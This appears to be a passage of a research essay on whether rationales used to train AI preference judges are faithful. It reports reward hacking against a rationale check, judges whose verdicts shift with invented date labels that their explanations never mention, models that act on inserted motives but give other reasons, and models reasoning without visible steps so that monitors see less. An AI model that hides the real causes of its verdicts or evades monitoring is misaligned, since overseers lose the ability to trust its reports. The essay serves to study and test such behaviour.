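| Con-J | No second query | Nothing | Sorts examples into good and bad |
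| ACRE | Question, picture and reasoning | Order of the options | Reward |
| Self-consistency sampling | Question, picture and start of the reasoning | Ending removed, noise added | Reward |
| CORA | Question, reasoning and answer | A classifier replaces the writer | Reward |
| GRPO-CARE | Question, video and reasoning | A slower copy replaces the writer | Reward |
| ConsistRM | Question and both replies | Nothing except chance | Label for a reward |

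### Filtering once and optimizing against the check

PARROT's teacher model writes its rationales before the check and is not trained on the results. Some rationales pass for bad reasons, but filtering does not lead the teacher to write more of them. When the check is used as a reward, the model that writes the rationales is trained on the results, so anything that helps a rationale pass becomes more common, whether or not it is a good reason.

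Suppose 95% of a writer's rationales give reasons and pass 80% of the time, while 5% simply state the verdict and pass 98% of the time. One round of filtering raises the share of bare verdicts from 5% to about 6%. If the writer then learns to reproduce the kept rationales exactly and the developer repeats the process, the share reaches 29% after ten rounds and 75% after twenty. Repeatedly filtering the same writer's rationales and training on the results therefore becomes a form of optimization. Reinforcement learning doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, but it also builds on small advantages.

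The writer could keep the same weak argument about the desk and add "so B is clearly the better edit" at the end, and its pass rate would rise with no improvement in the reasoning. The check would then reward explanations for leaking the verdict, whereas Hase and colleagues penalized them for it.

The risk that a rationale will pass the check just by stating the answer is greatest when the writer knows the label. In ACRE and CORA, the writer has to work out the answer, so stating it plainly raises agreement but not accuracy. If a developer used PARROT's check to reward PARROT's teacher, the teacher would earn the full reward by plainly stating the hint.

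Simply summing CORA's two rewards reduced accuracy, as did replacing the small classifier with GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-4o-mini, mismatches on CVBench fell to 6.0%, but accuracy was 75.3%, lower than with no agreement reward. Agreement can rise because the reasoning supports the same wrong answer that the model gives. On MathVision, CORA increased the share of responses that were consistent and correct by 6 percentage points, and the share that were consistent and wrong by 24. On PuzzleVQA, the increases were 11 and 2 points.

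After using their test as a reward, Yu and colleagues checked whether the model was passing by copying the question into its reasoning, which would give the second model the question both times. They deleted paraphrases of the question from the reasoning and scored it again. The scores had still improved, which removed most of the concern. Accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer reward alone. Their test removes the exact words of the answer, so it encourages stating the answer plainly less than PARROT's would.

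None of these experiments measures whether a writer learns to state its verdict more plainly under an unmasked check. In the nearest evidence, from Phan and colleagues, a writer that was given the answer sometimes added it to otherwise ordinary reasoning, but that writer was trained on a different objective. There is therefore good reason to expect the effect under PARROT's check, but no direct evidence of it. A developer could test for it by measuring the pass rate throughout training, both with the scores, winners and verdict words left in the rationale and with them removed. If only the unmasked rate rises, the writer is probably getting better at announcing the verdict but not at supporting it.

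## Why passing the check does not show faithful reasoning

A rationale can give a specific reason that is true of both pictures, and let a judge recover the label even though it contains no verdict words, yet still be unfaithful. "A has lost the notebook that lay beside the mug" meets all of these conditions, but it may have nothing to do with why anyone preferred B. A rationale is faithful only if it reports what produced the verdict, so its faithfulness depends on whose verdict it is meant to explain.

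### Whose reasoning?

The annotator chose B without explaining why. They may have liked B's warmer colors and never noticed the missing notebook, and the dataset contains no evidence either way. Passing the check shows that the missing notebook would be a good enough reason to choose B, but not that it was the annotator's reason.

The teacher wrote the rationale after reading the hint. If it would have chosen A without the hint, then the hint led it to support B, and a faithful account would be "I argued for B because the prompt stated that people preferred it." If it would have chosen B anyway, the notebook may be the reason it would have done so. The finished text looks the same in both cases. A developer could get some evidence of which case applies by running the teacher again without the hint and checking whether it gives the same verdict for the same reason.

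For the single-image examples, the prompt actually requires an unfaithful account, because the teacher has to hide its use of the kept rationale.

A pass shows that the rationale can lead a reader to verdict B. It does not show how the annotator or the teacher reached that verdict, which is what the rationale is supposed to explain. Only the judge that answers the re-query must have based its verdict on the rationale, because it sees no pictures.

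The student looks at both pictures, writes a comparison and favors one of them. People will eventually read these rationales as explanations, but the developer runs the check only on the examples the student learned from. A student can learn to write good arguments before a verdict without basing the verdict on them.

### Identical text, different causes

Nothing in the formula for the check records how the verdict came about, so the result can't depend on it.

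Suppose two judges compare the desk pictures, and both choose B and write that the notebook is missing from A. The first judge chose B for that reason. The second always chooses the brighter picture, which happens to be B, and then writes the best argument it can find. The pictures, verdict and text are identical, so both rationales pass. If someone brightened A, only the second judge would switch to A. The check never changes the pictures, so it can't reveal this difference.

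A faithful rationale can also fail:

| What produced the choice of B | Rationale | Faithful? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missing notebook | "A has lost the notebook." | Yes | Kept |
| B's brightness | "A has lost the notebook." | No | Kept |
| B's brightness | "I chose the brighter picture." | Yes | Discarded |
| A general impression | "I simply liked it more." | Yes | Discarded |

The third rationale fails only because the judge doesn't have the pictures and can't tell which one is brighter. The last one gives the judge no basis for a verdict, with or without the pictures. "I simply liked B more" would pass, but only through label leakage.

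People probably often choose pictures based on a general impression. The filter removes rationales that cite only a general impression and keeps those that contain an argument, so the student learns to give a reason every time and gets no practice at writing that it has no particular reason.

### Dates that change verdicts

Researchers can test for causes of a verdict that the rationale leaves out by changing something irrelevant and keeping everything else the same. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a test of creative writing. After each pair, they added invented statements that one text was from 2025 and the other from 1950. They asked a judge for its choice and a short reason, then swapped the dates and asked again.

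GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72 of the 100 pairs when it had the newer date, and in 42 when it had the older one, so at least 30 of its verdicts depended on the dates. The number may be higher, because any verdicts that changed in the opposite direction would have reduced the difference. None of its reasons mentioned a date. Marioriyad and colleagues report that the reasons referred instead to qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

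Nobody has run PARROT's check on these rationales, but most would probably pass. A reader told only that the first answer is clearer and more complete would choose it.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* extends the experiment to six judges and more kinds of label. The table shows the date-label results for five of them. The shift is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the judge chose the first text when it had the newer date and when it had the older one. The other columns give the share of explanations that mentioned the dates.

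| Judge | ELI5 shift | ELI5 mentions | LitBench shift | LitBench mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had the largest shift on stories, at 71 points, and never mentioned the dates.

Qwen3-235B seems much more open than GPT-4o on ELI5 because it mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations, but that rate is hard to interpret. It includes explanations for verdicts that the dates didn't change, so it doesn't show how often the judge mentioned the date when the date made the difference. Besides leaving out a real cause, an explanation can cite something that had little effect. In the same study, Qwen3-235B mentioned invented labels for the authors' ethnicity in 46% of its ELI5 explanations,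 but swapping those labels moved its choices by only 3 points.

Dates may be relevant to factual questions, since a recent explanation may be more accurate. That would justify the shift on ELI5, but a judge that had this reason could have stated it. The reason is also weaker for stories.

These judges had to give their choice before their reason, so the reason couldn't have influenced the choice. PARROT's student writes its reasons first when it compares two pictures, but this order doesn't guarantee that the reasons show what influenced the choice. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which biased prompts changed models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention the bias.

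All six judges are now old, and current ones may behave differently. Dates could also appear in 57% of the same model's explanations on one dataset and 5% on another, so a developer would have to measure this rate with their own judge and kind of data.

### Writing the evidence down first

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, ran similar tests on judges that compare two summaries of a document. The labels named the author of each summary as either a language model or an older program that extracts sentences. For most of the tests, a single language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so neither deserved to win. There were five conditions:

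- **Blind:** the judge sees no labels.
- **Truth:** the labels are correct.
- **Flip:** the labels are the wrong way round.
- **Placebo:** each summary has a badge that looks credible but carries no information.
- **Reveal-after:** the judge gives a verdict with the wrong labels, then sees the correct ones and may change its verdict.

The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When asked for a verdict and a brief explanation, they almost never called a tie in the blind condition, even though the summaries were equivalent. In the reveal-after condition, they changed 76 to 85% of their verdicts.

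Asking the judges to work through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding helped with the ties, which rose to between 71 and 84%. But the judges still changed 76 to 82% of their verdicts after the reveal.

A remedy called proof-before-preference worked much better. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting supporting passages, without giving a verdict. It cannot edit these notes later. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only the notes, and the totals decide the verdict. With this procedure, the judges changed only 5 to 22% of their verdicts after the reveal.

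Ties might explain part of the improvement. They rose to between 82 and 94% in the blind condition, and a judge that rarely states a preference has few to reverse. Ties can't explain all of it, because judges given only the criteria also called many ties and still changed most of their verdicts. A more serious gap is that Tapwal and colleagues report no control in which they asked the judges again without new labels, so some judges may have changed their verdicts simply because they were asked twice.

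The criteria made verdicts more sensitive to padding. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with fluent repetition, the chance of a verdict for that summary rose by 4 to 11 points with the ordinary prompt, 9 to 14 points with the criteria, and at most 2 points with fixed notes. PARROT's rationales also go through a list of aspects, and this result is a reason not to assume that such a list keeps out irrelevant influences.

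Holding the notes fixed doesn't guarantee that they are impartial. The printed prompt shows the judge the labels while it writes the notes, so it could record more faults in the summary with the less impressive label, and the later steps would preserve that bias. The prompt also includes the document and both summaries, so the judge may not follow the instruction to use only the notes. A stricter version would hide the labels during note-taking and the summaries during scoring.

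That stricter scoring step would closely resemble PARROT's check, except that the resulting verdict would become the judge's own answer. A developer could use PARROT's finished student in the same way, by having it describe both edits of the desk and then running a second query, without the pictures, that chooses between them from the description. The verdict would then come from the description by design. Accuracy might suffer because descriptions leave things out. A student biased toward bright pictures could also still list more faults in the darker one.

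Tapwal and colleagues also give a formal condition for faithfulness:

$$\Pr(r \mid X, e) = \Pr(r \mid X)$$

Here $r$ is the verdict, $X$ is the evidence in the texts and $e$ is the explanation. The condition requires that, once the evidence is fixed, knowing the explanation does not change the probability of any verdict. But this rules out some rationales that influence the verdict. The imaginary student in the probability example answered B 70% of the time overall and 90% of the time after writing the notebook rationale. That rationale made B more likely, as one would expect of a reason that matters, but the condition classifies it as unfaithful.

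Tapwal and colleagues measure whether verdicts and explanations stay the same when the labels change, which doesn't test this condition directly. They describe this stability as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. However, a faithful explanation can fail their test. A biased judge that prefers texts from 2025 and openly gives that as its reason is still explaining its verdict faithfully.

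### A reason that models follow but rarely report

Hao and colleagues put the influence in the model's reasoning, rather than in the prompt as in the date experiments. They tested three open models that write out their thoughts before answering, using 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. Hao and colleagues inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that gave a motive for leaving that item out, then let the model continue as if it had written the sentence itself.

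Some of the motives were extreme, such as hatred of humans. Others were more plausible, such as pseudoscientific groups' misuse of Einstein's name. Afterwards the researchers asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein. They counted an answer as disclosure only if it presented the inserted motive as the model's own reason.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the expected item, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
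| Lists with the item, extreme motive inserted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Lists with the item, plausible motive inserted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Disclosure, extreme motive | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Disclosure, plausible motive | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The inserted sentence changed the lists, so the written reasoning affected the models' answers. But the models usually gave another explanation, for example that they had focused on scientists who worked mostly in the 20th century.

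The reported disclosure rates may be too low for DeepSeek-R1. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up answers, which is the total number of lists with an inserted motive. That total includes lists that still contained the item, where there was no omission to explain. If the rates were calculated with those lists included, the rate among lists that did omit the item could be as high as 63% for plausible motives, but only 7% for extreme ones. The correction would be small for the two Qwen models.

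The experiment is about lists, so it doesn't show how often AI judges would do the same. Its most useful lesson for PARROT is about the order of writing. When the student compares two pictures, each justification can influence the scores after it, like the inserted sentence. In the single-image format, the score comes first, so the justification can't have produced it and is more like the answer to the follow-up question. That justification could influence only the scores for later aspects.

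### How much a model can do without writing

A rationale is more likely to have produced a verdict if the model couldn't have reached the verdict without it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a reason why models sometimes need written reasoning. A transformer can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces the next token, so a longer chain of reasoning has to go through the written text, where the model can store an intermediate result and read it again.

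AI models can do increasing amounts of reasoning between tokens, without writing it down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The best earlier model tested solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

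This was not a complete surprise. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, had reported in September that safety researchers saw less of Astra's reasoning in its visible text. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, report that models that predict ordinary text better after the first stage of training also reason better without written steps, and that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with text prediction. If this is right, the trend will be hard to avoid, because predicting text better is the main goal of that first stage.

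Choosing between two edited pictures of a desk takes a person perhaps half a minute, far below even the older limit of 6 minutes. The comparison is loose because the limits are for math and PARROT's 8-billion-parameter student is much weaker than Astra. Still, a model may not need to work out its answer in writing to judge a pair of pictures.

A developer could check whether the student needs the rationale by asking for its verdict without one. If it chose the same pictures as before, it wouldn't need the rationale to reach its verdicts. It might still use a rationale when there is one, so this test can't show that the model ignores it.

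### Testing what a verdict depends on

Tests of faithfulness have to change something and observe the effect. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes three kinds of evaluation. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) applies them by giving a separate monitor a model's reasoning without its final answer. In an intervention test, the researchers add an influence, such as a hint at the answer, and the monitor has to detect it. In a process test, the monitor identifies the steps taken, such as which theorems the model applied. In an outcome test, the monitor predicts a property of the answer, such as whether the model will claim to have finished a task for which it lacked information.

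PARROT's check is closest to the outcome test, since a reader predicts a verdict from a text. The intervention test comes closer to measuring faithfulness because the researchers know they have added a possible cause. Researchers could run versions of it on PARROT's student.

The simplest test is to swap something irrelevant, as in the date experiments. A developer could show the student the same two pictures in both orders. If it favors whichever picture comes second while its rationales cite shadows and missing objects, the rationales have left out a cause. This test detects only influences that somebody thought to test. A student unaffected by order could still favor bright pictures, so passing several such tests doesn't rule out other influences.

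The developer could also edit the rationale and let the student continue from there. For example, they could change "A has lost the notebook" to "B has lost the notebook" and see which picture the student then favors. The table shows how the results would differ between a student that takes its verdict from the text and one that takes it from the pictures.

| Notebook missing in | Rationale reports it missing in | Verdict if the text decides | Verdict if the pictures decide |
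|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B | B |
| A | B | A | B |
| B | A | B | A |
| B | B | A | A |

In normal use, a correct rationale matches the pictures, as in the top and bottom rows, so only the mismatched rows distinguish the two students. The developer would also have to edit the scores and aspect winners, since a student could ignore the sentence about the notebook and copy its verdict from those.

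A student that still chooses B after the edit may have decided on its verdict before writing the rationale, but it may also have checked the picture again and found the edited rationale false, as a good judge should. If the verdict changes with the edit, it depends on the text, but the text may leave out what led the student to write it. For example, brightness could have made the student favor B from the start, so that it looked only for faults in A and found the notebook. The verdict would then depend on the sentence about the notebook, but that sentence would not mention brightness.

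*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes "influence" (why a model gave an answer) from "process" (what steps it took). As its title indicates, monitoring can fail even when the model needs its written reasoning, so evidence that a model uses its rationale is not enough to show that its reasoning is faithful.

A third approach is to test whether the rationale predicts what the judge will do when its inputs change. Suppose the student prefers B and gives the notebook missing from A as its main reason, but also says that A has the better shadow. A reader should expect it to prefer A once the notebook is back in A, and the developer can check this by making that edit and running the student again. This test would expose many of the explanations in the experiment by Hao and colleagues as unfaithful. If a model had left Einstein out because of when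 he worked, it should also leave him out when nobody inserts a motive, but it included him in more than 99% of those lists.

Predictions on changed inputs have limits too. If the student preferred B for both the notebook and the colors, it may still choose B after the notebook returns, even though its account was true but incomplete. Editing the picture may also alter the lighting or sharpness. A reader may predict the new verdict correctly without using the rationale, so the developer has to compare predictions made with and without it. In the ALMANACS experiments, written rationales didn't improve such predictions on average. Even when a rationale does improve them, this shows only that it helps predict the judge's behavior in the cases tested, not that it describes how the judge works.

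### Does training text have to be faithful?

Wang and colleagues can reply that they never promised faithfulness and ask only for predictive sufficiency. Training text can also be useful without recording anyone's actual reasoning. Students learn from the worked solutions in a math textbook, even though these are usually much tidier than the path by which the author found them. Similarly, a student model trained on thousands of true remarks about missing notebooks and wrong shadows may learn to look for such things, whatever the annotators were thinking.

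This reply is right about the training data. To train a judge that agrees with people and points out real faults, a developer needs examples that are relevant and true. It matters little whether they match the private reasons behind 80,000 choices.

There is some evidence that rewarding informative text can improve what a model writes about its own answers. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. This made monitoring easier in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer in other models. A property related to predictive sufficiency can therefore be worth training for. However, this reasoning has to be informative about what the same model goes on to do, whereas PARROT's rationales have to predict someone else's choice. More informative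 reasoning can still leave out an influence, as the date experiments show for judges' explanations.

The reply works less well for some other claims about RationalRewards. Wang and colleagues describe the rationale as "the explanatory mechanism underlying the preference" before narrowing "explanatory" to mean predictive sufficiency. They also write of recovering rationales from preference data, as if the reasons were already in the data. The check supports only the weaker claim that the teacher can construct a reason that fits the choice.

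RationalRewards relies on mediation again to explain why its model resists reward hacking, in which an image generator earns higher scores without making better pictures. The paper argues that the model has to write coherent reasoning before it gives a score, which makes it difficult to inflate the score without visual evidence. This works only if the reasoning constrains the score. In the single-image format, the justification for each aspect comes too late to constrain that aspect's score. The generators did improve, but the human labels and more stable scoring could explain this without the justifications.

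Faithfulness also matters to anyone who acts on a critique to change the verdict. Wang and colleagues suggest using RationalRewards for explainable quality control, where it would select pictures for a dataset and give reasons. Suppose it rejects dark pictures but always cites a flaw in a shadow. The flaws may be real, and anyone could predict the rejection from the critiques. But if an artist fixed the shadow, RationalRewards would reject the picture again because it would still be dark.

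A developer can test whether a picture's score depends on the fault named in the critique by repairing only that fault and scoring the picture again. As a control, the developer would repair a different fault of similar size in another copy and score that too. If repairing the named fault raises the score much more, the score does depend on it. Wang and colleagues show that rewriting requests after a critique leads to better pictures on outside benchmarks. The critiques must therefore point to real faults fairly often, but the scores could still depend on something else.
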